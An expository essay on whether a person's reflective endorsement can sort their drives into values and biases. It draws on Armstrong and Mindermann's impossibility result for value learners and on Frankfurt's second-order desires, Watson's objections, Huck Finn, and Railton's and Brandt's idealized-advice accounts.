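# Using a person's reflective endorsement to sort their drives into values and biases

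## Why behavior alone cannot separate a value from a bias

The endorsement test is a proposed rule for sorting a person's drives into values and biases. A drive is anything in a person that regularly pushes their choices one way, such as a taste for company, a fear of heights, or a habit of buying whatever is at the front of the shelf. Values are drives that are part of what the person wants, and biases are drives that lead them away from what they want. Under the test, a drive counts as a value if the person approves of it after thinking about it, which is called reflective endorsement, and as a bias if they disown it. Philosophers have discussed versions of this idea since at least the 1970s. Artificial intelligence researchers faced the same sorting problem when they began to plan value learners, which are systems that infer what a person wants from their behavior, words or answers and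 then act on it.

A man who eats a bowl of cereal at eleven most nights may do so because he enjoys the food and the quiet house, and would miss the habit if he gave it up. Or he may want to sleep well but fail to resist the cereal, even though a full stomach keeps him awake. An onlooker would see the same behavior in both cases. A friend who believed the first explanation would buy him more cereal, while one who believed the second would leave it off the shopping list. Anyone who built a value learner to order his groceries would also have to decide which explanation was right.

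Economics usually avoids this problem by defining a preference by the choice itself. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that this definition is inadequate here because it ignores the process that produces the choice. One of his examples is a task in which children point at one of two trays and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get the tray with two, although they understand the rule. If their choice defined their preference, we would have to conclude that they prefer two treats to five.

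The obvious repair is to allow for mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), using simulated diners who cross a small grid to reach a vegetarian cafe or a donut store. Some of the diners discount the future hyperbolically. In the simplest version, an outcome *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full worth. If each step is a day, such a person prefers $100 now (valued at 100) to $110 tomorrow (55), but prefers $110 in 31 days (about 3.44) to $100 in 30 days (about 3.23). When the thirtieth day arrives, they switch to the $100.

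In one set of three walks, the diner ended up at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. A model that doesn't allow for temptation yields a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe visit as noise. The model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the cafe. That is only slightly above one half, but it favors the opposite preference, and the results differ only because the models permit different mistakes.

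### Planners and rewards

Evans and colleagues drew up that list in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without one. They describe a person with three objects:

- The policy, π, is the complete rule of the person's behavior: for every situation, what they do in it.
- The reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 and stands for what the person wants.
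- The planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy. All of the person's good sense goes into it, and all of their biases.

A planner *p* and a reward *R* are compatible with the behavior π when *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, so further observation adds nothing. The observer must then work out which planner and reward produced π.

Behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for every policy π and every reward function, some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) produces π from that reward function. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

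Suppose the man in the kitchen can only eat or go to bed at eleven, and he eats. Each row below uses invented numbers that give this result.

| Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for bed | The drive to eat is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | a value |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | a bias, and he fails every time |
| Indifferent: eats whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | neither, since he wants nothing |
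| Impatient: halves any reward that comes the next day | 0.6 | 1 | a bias of the familiar sort |

The last row shows the second reading given at the start. He values sleep more than cereal, but the benefit of sleep arrives in the morning, so at eleven it weighs only 0.5 and he eats the cereal.

Observing more of the man's behavior does not settle the question. Suppose he asks his wife to hide the box. An observer who already assumes that he thinks clearly in the afternoon and badly at night will see someone fighting a temptation. But the request is one more action in the policy, and the anti-rational planner can explain it too. If the request has a negative reward, he makes it because he acts against his own preferences. What he says is also behavior, so if he says that he wishes he could stop, a pair in which he likes cereal and also likes to complain about it fits just as well.

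A value learner also cannot guarantee low regret by choosing a compromise policy while every reward function remains possible. Regret is the gap between the reward the best policy would have received and the reward the chosen policy receives. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

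When Armstrong presented the argument in a blog post, a reader objected that one ordinary observation rules out the strange pairs. The reader had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich, but the anti-rational pair implies a wish to be stabbed in the gut. Armstrong replied that ruling out any one reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but a great many others remain, and an observer who keeps excluding them ends up specifying the right answer by hand. The reader maintained that such tests rule out large groups of harmful reward functions at once. They never settled how much one has to assume. But the sandwich is evidence against the anti-rational pair only if we already assume that people generally don't want to stab themselves, and we can't get that assumption from watching someone make a sandwich.

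### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether that rule, Occam's razor, can pick out the right pair. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

The absurd pairs are barely longer than a program for the man's policy. The indifferent planner is that program with a reward of zero attached. A rational pair needs only a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for everything else, plus a short search for the action with the highest reward. Negating both halves of that pair gives the anti-rational one. Any compatible pair generates the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy, and these three are close to the minimum length. Under the rational pair, the man has no biases and every habit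 he has is a value, so the value learner orders more cereal.

A sensible pair has to specify much more: how strongly the person is drawn to the kitchen, whether cereal draws them more than toast, and how much of the pull is appetite and how much is weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details add information beyond the policy and so make the sensible pair longer than the absurd ones. This is a conjecture, and their case for it is mostly qualitative. It can be disputed, because human behavior is itself very complicated, and the shortest program that produces it might include the person's real wants and failings, even if those take a lot of information to describe.

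That reply does not answer the other half of the result. Flipping the sign of both parts of any sensible pair (*p*, *R*) gives a new pair that produces the same behavior, because the two minus signs cancel. The new pair is longer only by the few symbols needed to write those signs. Simplicity therefore cannot separate what the man wants from its exact opposite, even if the sensible pair is the shortest of all. This claim depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could devise a contrived language in which the right answer is a single character, but only by already having the right answer.

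### What later work has had to add

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer rewards from behavior, and most of its methods assume a particular planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyzes how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of the common assumptions, and how far a person may depart from the assumed planner before the inferred reward goes wrong. Some ambiguity remains even when the assumed planner is right. The problem is worse for people like the late-night eater, who weigh the near future as the impatient planner does. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) concludes that their behavior does not contain enough information about the reward to identify the policy that would be best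 for them, even if an observer has correctly guessed what kind of mistake they make.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept the impossibility result and get around it by training a model on a second source of data, examples of behavior paired with the true rewards behind them. On simulated robot tasks, the model recovers the goal even from very poor demonstrations. The experimenters know the true rewards because they set the goals. Nobody has such data for late-night eaters, and anyone compiling it would first have to decide which of the eaters' drives were values.

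The same gap appears in the comparisons that developers use to train chat assistants, where a person picks the better of two answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where Δ is the real difference in worth, β is the person's level of attention, and η is a default pull toward one side. For any values of worth and attention, some default would produce the same choices, so the three cannot be separated from the choices alone. An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people noticed.

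Xing also finds that other measurements can help. In 31,854 judgments of tilted bars, response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the choice itself carried 0.0001. But the experimenters had set the right answer there too, so they could tell what a slow response meant by checking it against the bars.

An observer might also examine a person's brain scan or a program's source code. Armstrong considers this in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, a post from early 2018, and thinks it could make the problem easier. But the impossibility result still applies, because someone has to decide which internal parts represent what the person wants.

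### The person's own verdict as the missing assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premise a normative assumption. It concerns which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and observation cannot supply it. People rely on such premises constantly and often agree on them. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the routes of diners whose earlier walks suggested that they liked the cafe. When a diner headed toward the cafe but stopped for donuts, people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation.

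*Normative assumptions*, a post in the same line of work, points out that much of this shared understanding concerns what ought to be irrelevant. Nobody thinks a person is inconsistent for choosing cereal over curry at breakfast and curry over cereal at lunch, because the time of day and the person's appetite are good reasons to choose differently. The two readings of the man in the kitchen differ on whether eleven at night is a good reason to want cereal or should make no difference.

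Reflective endorsement is one candidate for the assumption. It lets him decide, by giving his considered view authority over the rest of what he does. It comes in three forms. The oldest is based on whether he wants to have this craving at all, which would be a second-order desire, a desire about his own desires. Another is based on what an idealized adviser, a better informed and clearer-thinking version of the man, would say he should want. The third is to ask him and record the answer.

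Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of simply relying on a person's reflective endorsement. They point out that a person's view of their own rationality shifts with their history and with how someone presents the issue. Asking people which of their answers to trust does not solve this problem, because their reply is subject to the same influences.

At the end of February 2018, Armstrong published another post, on whether a person's own picture of their motives could sort their drives into values and biases. A reader agreed that people should be able to make a decent attempt, but worried about those who keep changing their minds. For example, a philosopher who takes heroin might go back and forth for years on whether the drug gives him what he fully wants, while the experience of taking it stays the same. Waiting for his final view may not help, since he may never settle on one. The reader suggested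 that for some drives there may be no fact about whether they are values or biases. Armstrong replied that the question is indeterminate in principle, but that good judgments are possible in practice.

The first half of that reply follows from the theorem. The second half is a guess that people's assumptions about one another are stable enough to use. The guess is probably right for the man with the cereal if he gives the same verdict at breakfast as at eleven with the spoon in his hand.

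## The unwilling addict and the test of second-order desires

In his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known account of what it means for a person to endorse one of their own drives. Watson (1982) reprinted the essay in the collection *Free Will*, which also contains a critical essay of his own. Frankfurt wanted to explain what makes a creature a person and when a person's will is free, so anyone who uses his method to sort drives into values and biases is extending it.

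Frankfurt starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do something or to refrain from it. People have many of these at once, and some conflict or escape their notice. He uses "will" for whichever one moves the person to act. Second-order desires are about first-order ones, as when a smoker wishes not to want a cigarette.

Frankfurt then imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving felt like. The doctor wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he couldn't. Frankfurt contrasts him with a man who wants to be moved to act by his desire to concentrate on his work. This man would not be satisfied if he felt some desire to concentrate but did something else. Frankfurt calls the second man's wish a second-order volition, which is the wish that a particular desire be one's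 will.

The difference matters for sorting drives. Suppose the doctor gets his wish and begins to crave the drug. If a friend asks whether he wants to have the craving, he will say yes, and a friend who took that as an endorsement would fetch him the drug. The friend should instead ask whether he wants the craving to determine what he does.

### Three addicts

This makes the endorsement test more exact. The test is now whether the person wants the drive to move them to act. If they have no preference about that, the test doesn't classify the drive as a value or a bias.

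Frankfurt describes three addicts who have the same physiological condition and who all give in whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. The willing addict is delighted with his and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no second-order volitions.

| Addict | First-order desires | Which desire he wants to win | The craving is |
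|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | To take the drug, and to refrain | The desire to refrain | a bias |
| Willing | To take the drug | The craving | a value |
| Wanton | To take the drug, and perhaps also to refrain | He has no preference | not sorted |

The first two rows are what most people would expect. The wanton is harder to picture, because he need not be stupid or impulsive. He may plan carefully to get the drug, and he may feel torn when he takes it, but he doesn't care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt counts all very young children and all animals with desires as wantons, and allows that some adults may be too. We therefore need another rule to work out what is good for a toddler or a dog.

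The rule can also fail to classify a thoughtful adult's drives. Frankfurt says that people can be ambivalent or deceive themselves about their second-order desires just as they can about their first-order ones. Someone who both wants and does not want their ambition to run their life, and cannot resolve the conflict, may have no second-order volition about it. In that case the rule cannot classify their ambition as a value or a bias, just as it cannot classify the wanton's desires, even though they have thought about the question a great deal and the wanton has not.

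### What the sorting rule adds to Frankfurt

Frankfurt's conclusions about the addicts concern freedom and responsibility. The willing addict's will is not free, since the craving would win whether or not he wanted it to. In Frankfurt's view, he still takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it. We could accept both conclusions without knowing whether a friend who brings him the drug is helping him.

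Frankfurt holds that an addict's second-order volition makes one of his desires more truly his own. The sorting rule also assumes that serving the desires that are most his own serves him. Frankfurt gives little support for this assumption, and he says in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. Capricious volitions are no problem for deciding whose will it is, because people's whims are their own, but they matter more to the friend with the drug, who needs to know what would serve the addict.

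Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, points out that philosophers have had two separate reasons for asking when a desire "belongs to" someone. They want to decide what we may fairly judge the person for, and to say what makes the person who they are. He thinks that greed or envy can count in a moral assessment of someone who rejects the feeling and never acts on it. He also describes a husband who cares about his wife's feelings but has to remind himself to consider them. She might reasonably regret that he needs the reminder, even though his considered view is what she would want. So a drive that someone disowns can still be part of what they are like, and when we call it a bias, we decide only whether to encourage it.

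The willing addict raises a further doubt, because his approval may be a product of his addiction. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, develops this doubt using Richard Double's conditions for free choice, which include self-knowledge and a readiness to examine one's desires critically. An addict might believe he takes the drug only because he wants to, when in fact he has adjusted his wishes to a craving he cannot resist. Or he might know that the drug shortens lives and want a long life more than he wants the drug, but still approve of his addiction because he has not connected the two.

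Frankfurt's description contains a partial answer, because his willing addict would work to bring the craving back if it weakened. If an addict's approval were only an adjustment to the craving, it would probably weaken as the craving did, so his attitude after some weeks without the drug is better evidence than his attitude while taking it. But Frankfurt's addict passes this test by stipulation, and the test would not detect the faulty reasoning in Rostbøll's other example.

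### Why the second desire should outrank the first

Suppose the unwilling addict also finds his own disapproval priggish and wishes it had less of a hold on him. If we stop at his second-order volition, the craving is a bias. If we go up one more level, the disapproval is also a bias, because he disowns it too, and we lose our reason for calling the craving one. A fourth-order desire could restore the original verdict, so how we classify the craving depends on the level at which we stop.

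Watson's general objection to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975) is that someone could be a wanton about their second-order desires. A second-order volition is itself a desire, and the person who has it may not care whether it prevails. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, then that desire needs the support of a fourth-order one, and so on without end. If it needs no such support, we need to know why first-order desires do. Watson argues that adding higher-order desires to the conflict only increases the number of competing desires.

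Frankfurt anticipated this in his 1971 essay. He grants that nothing in theory limits the number of levels, and that common sense and "a saving fatigue" may be all that stops people from forming desires of ever higher orders. But he also thinks a person can stop without being arbitrary. When the man at his desk commits himself decisively to the desire to work, the commitment "resounds" through every higher order, and he can properly say that no question remains about whether he wants to want to work.

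Watson replied that this is still arbitrary, because refusing to go on is not a reason for having stopped. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also finds the solution makeshift. Watson had a second objection, which seems to me more damaging to the sorting rule.

If decisive commitment gives a desire its authority, then it makes no difference whether the desire is first-order or second-order, and a person could just as well commit directly to a course of action.

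Frankfurt returned to the problem in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), where, as Rostbøll reports, he concedes that a desire has no special authority merely because it is of a higher order. He compares committing to a desire with accepting the answer to a sum. A person can check the sum as often as they like, but at some point they accept the answer without reservation because they believe that any further accurate check would confirm it. A commitment to a desire is likewise decisive if the person believes that no further accurate inquiry would change their mind.

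This answers the charge of arbitrariness, since a person with that belief has a reason to stop. It is less successful as an account of authority. A sum has a right answer before anyone checks it, which is why careful checks agree. But Frankfurt says that the decision itself makes the desire fully the person's own, so there is no earlier fact for later checks to confirm. The person is only predicting their own future opinions, and the prediction may be wrong. Rostbøll adds the objection, which he credits to Michael Bratman, that people sometimes make decisions they don't identify with.

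In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt replaced decision with satisfaction. Someone is satisfied with a higher-order desire if they have no interest in changing their condition. This requires no further attitude, so the series of levels ends there. Rostbøll accepts that this may stop the regress, but he observes that a person who has no interest in change and need not do anything about it sounds much like a wanton. Frankfurt's defense is that the lack of interest must come from the person's understanding and evaluation of their own condition. Rostbøll cannot see how anyone could evaluate their condition without taking a stance on it, which was supposed to be unnecessary.

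This also causes a practical problem for sorting drives. A satisfied person and a wanton might both say they would leave things as they are, and we would have to find out which of them had considered the matter. In his later essays, Frankfurt makes it reasonable to stop asking at some point, but he does not explain why the answer we have reached by then should overrule the craving.

### Watson's alternative

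Watson thought the authority comes from judgments about what is good. He distinguished desiring something from valuing it. One of his examples is a woman who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, but sees no value at all in the child's death. On this view, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make for a good and defensible life. Someone deciding what to do normally asks first which action is most worth doing, and their preferences about their own desires follow from the answer.

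Watson's account gives the same verdict as Frankfurt's on the unwilling addict, provided that his hatred of the addiction rests on a judgment of this kind. It gives a different verdict on a man who has chosen celibacy because he thinks it will be the most fulfilling life for him. He does not want his sexual desires to move him to act, so they are biases under the rule drawn from Frankfurt. But he may still think that sex has value and that he loses something by giving it up. Watson contrasts him with a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and that he loses nothing by resisting them. A friend who treated the two men alike would fail to see that the first has made a sacrifice.

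Watson also answers the regress, arguing that people can reject one of their principles only by relying on others that they keep, so nobody can step outside all of their values to judge them from a higher level. His account is harder to apply, though. He notes that some desires color a person's judgment, so that what they want seems worthwhile only while they want it. He therefore specifies that the person must judge in a cool moment, but someone has to decide which moments are cool. In his 1982 introduction, Watson says that Frankfurt's theory does not deal with indoctrination, since the citizens of *Brave New World* might have the wills they want, and he admits in a footnote that his own theory has the same gap.

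### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

A lecturer's notes on Frankfurt's essay for a class at Pomona College include a request that students think of someone who wants to be rid of a desire but would be freer acting on it. Huck Finn, whom philosophers often discuss, fits this description fairly well. In chapter 16 of Mark Twain's novel, he is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather".

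As Huck sets off, Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Huck slows down. Two men looking for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Afterward he thinks he has done wrong through weakness.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes this as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, by which he means fellow-feeling of every sort. He points out that Huck's reasons all favor turning Jim in. Huck has arguments about property and gratitude for doing so, and only a sick feeling against it. If we apply the endorsement test on the river, Huck's wish to do his duty is a value and his sympathy for Jim is a bias. Watson's version gives the same result, because Huck clearly judges that he ought to turn Jim in. Anyone who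 used either version to help Huck would therefore help him hand Jim over.

A defender can reply that the test is only meant to find out what a person wants, and that people can have bad values. Nomy Arpaly's reading of the novel challenges this reply. As Clarke (2020) explains in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Arpaly holds that Huck comes to perceive Jim as a person during their journey without ever reasoning his way to that conclusion. She thinks his racism is shallow compared with his concern for Jim. If she is right, the test is wrong about what Huck himself wants, because it discards his deeper concern for Jim in favor of values he picked up from his neighbors.

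Clarke doubts that Huck's feelings deserve this much credit. Late in the book, Huck joins Tom Sawyer in a make-believe prison escape that keeps Jim locked up for weeks. They fill his cabin with rats, snakes and spiders and hide metal in his food, which damages his teeth, and Huck shows no concern. Even in chapter 16, he sympathizes with a stranger who owns Jim's children but feels nothing for the children. Clarke's evidence counts against any general policy of trusting sympathy over judgment. But the test still fails in the scene with the two men, where sympathy was plainly the better guide.

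The defender's best reply is that Huck has not reflected. He has applied a rule he learned in Missouri, and he has never asked whether one person can own another. Both Bennett and Clarke give this reply some support. Bennett says Huck cannot or will not think abstractly, and fails to see that people can revise their principles by checking them against their sympathies. His example of someone who did so is the poet Wilfred Owen, who went from an enthusiastic soldier to something close to a pacifist because of what he experienced in the First World War. Bennett does not think sympathy should always win. He believes it was right to fight in the Second World War, even though its horrors might have led a participant to doubt it. Clarke argues that Huck could have reached a better judgment, since he knew what abolitionists were and strongly disapproved of sales that split up families. But after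 lying to the two men, Huck resolves to stop worrying about right and wrong and do "whichever come handiest". Clarke takes the cruelty of the later chapters as a lesson in what happens when people stop deliberating.

Frankfurt's version offers the defender more, because a second-order volition need not be a moral judgment. In chapter 31 of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck writes a letter that would return Jim to his owner, then tears it up and declares that he is willing to go to hell. He still believes that helping Jim is wicked, but he seems by now to want his loyalty to Jim to move him. On that reading, Frankfurt's rule does better than Watson's, because it counts the loyalty as a value while Watson's still counts it as a bias.

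Still, more reflection does not always help. Bennett discusses Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian and considerable philosopher, who argued carefully that sinners deserve to suffer forever because offenses against an infinitely good God are infinitely bad, and only an infinite punishment fits them. Edwards had thought far longer than Huck, but Bennett suspects that he had little sympathy to check his conclusions against. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, did have some. Bennett reads one of his speeches as praise for men who keep their human feelings while acting against them. Himmler wanted his men to feel pity but not be moved by it, which is the attitude Frankfurt's doctor takes to his craving. If his men agreed with him, their pity was a bias under the rule.

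So before seeing the verdict, the defender needs to say what kind of reflection would count. Otherwise we can use "he has not thought about it enough" as an excuse whenever the test gives an answer we dislike.

### The philosopher who uses heroin

The reply on Huck's behalf also assumes that enough reflection would settle a person's view. A possible counterexample is the philosopher who uses heroin, whom a reader proposed in the discussion under *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*. Introspection, philosophical argument or looking at scans of his own brain could each change his mind about the drug without changing the experience of taking it.

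Suppose an addict endorses his craving one year, rejects it the next, and later endorses it again. In Frankfurt's terms, he goes from willing addict to unwilling addict and back, and his craving goes from value to bias and back. If his verdicts try to describe a fact about the craving, some of them must be mistaken, but neither the craving nor the experience of it shows which. If his verdict instead makes the craving a value, as Frankfurt's 1987 essay suggests, he is right every time, and a friend who wants to help him has to support the craving when he endorses it and oppose it when he rejects it.

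A person who keeps changing his mind need not be ambivalent, since he may hold each view firmly while it lasts. But he can't easily meet Frankfurt's standard for a decisive commitment, which requires him to believe that no further accurate inquiry would change his mind, because his own history is evidence against that. Satisfaction with his current view doesn't help much either, since he could still come across a new argument a month later.

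The reader thought such a person might want an AI system to do the examination for him and act on the view he would reach after long thought. The reader also saw that this process might diverge, with more thought taking the person further from an answer. Armstrong replied that changes of opinion were one of the major issues, and connected them with learning processes that someone can rig or influence. If the philosopher's verdict depends on which argument he meets next, then whoever chooses his reading has some control over whether heroin counts as one of his values. He could wait to decide until he has heard all the arguments, but he has no way of knowing when he has.

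## The dehydrated traveler and the test of idealized advice

Several philosophers have tried to get around the heroin user's difficulty by imagining an idealized adviser, a version of the same person who has heard every argument, knows all the relevant facts, and reasons without mistakes. They ask what this adviser would want the actual person to want. A drive counts as a value if the adviser favors it and as a bias if not.

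Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, illustrates the idea with Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which is common among tourists and hard for them to notice. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen his dehydration. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness, although he would find them distasteful. A fully informed Lonnie, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, would know all this and want Lonnie to want the clear fluids.

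Railton set out to explain what makes something good for a person, leaving aside whether it is morally good. Using his account to sort drives therefore extends it, but less than the same use extends Frankfurt's, because Railton was already asking what would be good for Lonnie.

### Building the adviser

Applied to a drive, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the improvements. Railton gives the person unlimited powers of thought and imagination, faultless reasoning from ends to means, and full information about their body, mind, circumstances and history.
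2. Build the adviser by making these improvements to the actual person, so that Lonnie-Plus starts out with Lonnie's tastes and past.
3. Ask the adviser what he would want himself to want if he were about to take the actual person's place.
4. Compare the drive with the answer. Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear fluids, so the craving for milk is a bias.

Lonnie could think hard about his craving for milk, endorse it, and still be wrong, because reflection alone would not tell him that he was dehydrated. Railton says in a footnote that if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want his desire for it to be effective. Wanting a desire to be effective is almost exactly what Frankfurt means by a second-order volition. Reflective endorsement and idealized advice agree once Lonnie has the missing fact, but until then only the adviser gives the right answer.

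Railton compares Lonnie with Tad, a traveler in the same condition who wants clear fluids and drinks them. Lonnie stays listless, while Tad perks up whether he knows the standard treatment or his tastes just happen to suit his condition. Milk wouldn't help Lonnie even if he were sure it was good for him.

On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks. His adviser, Lonnie-Plus, wants the fluids for him because of those facts, but the adviser's opinion doesn't make them good for him. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. An expert who knew all the relevant physics might put the probability of a certain rate of decay in a piece of uranium at one fifth, but the laws of physics make it one fifth, and the expert's judgment only reflects them. Someone asking what is good for Lonnie therefore has something to discover,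 unlike someone applying Frankfurt's checks to a commitment.

### Why the adviser gives advice and not an example

Lonnie-Plus already knows everything, so he has no wish to learn more. If Lonnie copied him, Lonnie would see no point in asking a pharmacist what was wrong, which is what he most needs to do. Railton avoids this problem by asking what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie in Lonnie's situation. Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, calls this the advice model and contrasts it with the example model, on which people should do whatever their idealized selves would want to do in ideal circumstances.

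Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (2016) sets out in detail Smith's best-known case for the advice model, which adapts an example of Watson's. A squash player suffers a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racket. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands, but if the actual player walked over, she would be unable to stop herself from hitting her opponent. An adviser who knows this will want her to leave the court and calm down. Overton (1996), reviewing the paper in which Smith makes the argument, says it is better to ask my calmer self what he would do if he were me than what I would do if I were him.

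When sorting drives, an adviser's warning against acting on a drive is not enough to make it a bias. Suppose the player is furious but also feels a sporting impulse to congratulate the winner. The adviser does not want her to act on that impulse either, because it would bring her within reach of her opponent. If every drive the adviser warned against were a bias, her impulse to congratulate the winner would count as one. Railton distinguishes between what is good for someone in one respect and what is good for them on balance, and the same distinction applies here. The adviser can favor her wish to shake hands and still tell her not to act on it today.

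We also need to know why the adviser thinks a person should have or drop a want, because dropping a want may be the best way to satisfy it. An insomniac may lie awake because he longs so much for sleep. His adviser would want him to stop longing for it, but only so that he could sleep. A friend who concluded from this advice that his wish for sleep was a bias would see no reason to help him sleep, for example by turning down the radio.

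### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher whose work Railton says he benefited from, proposed a different procedure, called cognitive psychotherapy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and as vividly as possible, and the desires that survive are the rational ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists it among half a dozen ways philosophers have idealized people in order to say what they have reason to do.

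This procedure gives the same result for Lonnie, provided that thinking about cramps and dehydration puts him off milk. The difference shows when someone already has the facts. Suppose a woman fears all dogs because a terrier bit her when she was four. She knows that most dogs are harmless, so telling her again would achieve nothing. Brandt's procedure would have her picture friendly dogs repeatedly until the belief affected her feelings. If the fear faded, it would count as a bias.

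But if the fear survived the treatment, we would have to count it as a value, even if she hated it and it kept her out of every park in the city. A drive can persist despite the facts because it expresses something the person deeply cares about, or because it took hold early and is hard to change. Brandt's procedure does not distinguish these cases. An adviser might handle the woman's case better, since he could want her to be rid of a fear he could not remove.

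David Velleman raised a different problem in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988). People can represent the same facts in more than one way, and how they do so affects which desires survive. Suppose a man is thinking of moving to a village where he would have few neighbors. He can picture this as a string of peaceful evenings or as a string of empty ones. Both pictures are vivid and accurate, but his wish to move may survive one and not the other. He could use both, but then he has to decide how long to spend on each and which to think about last, and the facts about the village do not settle either choice.

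### Whether one mind could compare all the lives

Lonnie-Plus has to compare only two drinks, but an adviser to someone choosing a career or a spouse would have to know what it would be like to live each possible life. David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), and Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), doubted that one mind could know this about every one of those lives.

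Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls an example from his earlier article. An adviser who is supposed to know what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like cannot learn this by having them in turn, because after one kiss the rest would no longer be first kisses. The same difficulty affects much larger parts of a life. A woman who has never doubted her religion lives differently from one who has doubted it and returned, and an adviser who remembers being an atheist cannot easily recover what it is like never to have considered atheism.

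If the adviser's memory were erased after each life and all the memories were restored at the end, he would have had every experience fresh. But he would have to compare the lives while remembering all of them, and he would then remember the untroubled faith alongside other people's doubts. Alternatively, he could rely on reports and imagination, as people do when they read a biography and wonder whether they would have liked that life. That is often useful, but we could no longer claim that the adviser knows exactly what he is comparing.

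Railton recognizes that it may be unclear what a fully informed person would want. He notes that we are often fairly sure how someone's desires would change if they learned one or two things, as with Lonnie and the milk. A large change in belief can be made through a series of small ones, so we might start from these cases and work out step by step what the fully informed adviser would want. He admits that this depends on a "big 'if'", because the order in which the person learned things might affect what they ended up wanting. If the order matters, there may be several fully informed versions of the same person who give different advice.

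These problems matter much less when the question is small. Nobody has to live many different lives to learn that milk is bad for a dehydrated man, and a doctor who had never met Lonnie could tell him so. The woman deciding whether to leave her religion would need the adviser far more, but we have the least idea what the adviser would say to her.

### An adviser who has become someone else

Rosati and Don Loeb, whose "Full-Information Theories of Individual Good" also appeared in 1995, suggested that the improvements might change the person too much. Someone who had vividly experienced thousands of lives might find ordinary friendships dull, or feel only pity for his former self. We could still call him an improved version of that self, but it isn't clear why his former self should defer to him.

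Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world contains tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in enormously complex patterns. He can't explain why this is good, though he suggests that it is a little like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. He warns Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the changes that produced galaxy Joe. But he would also agree if those changes had simply replaced his values, so he can't use his later agreement to decide whether to trust the changes.

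Railton had seen part of this problem. He compares it to measuring preferences, where asking people to reflect on what they want can change what they want. Similarly, giving someone the knowledge they need to judge their interests may change those interests. To correct for this, he asks the adviser to imagine being in the actual person's place, but he concedes that the adviser may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside completely.

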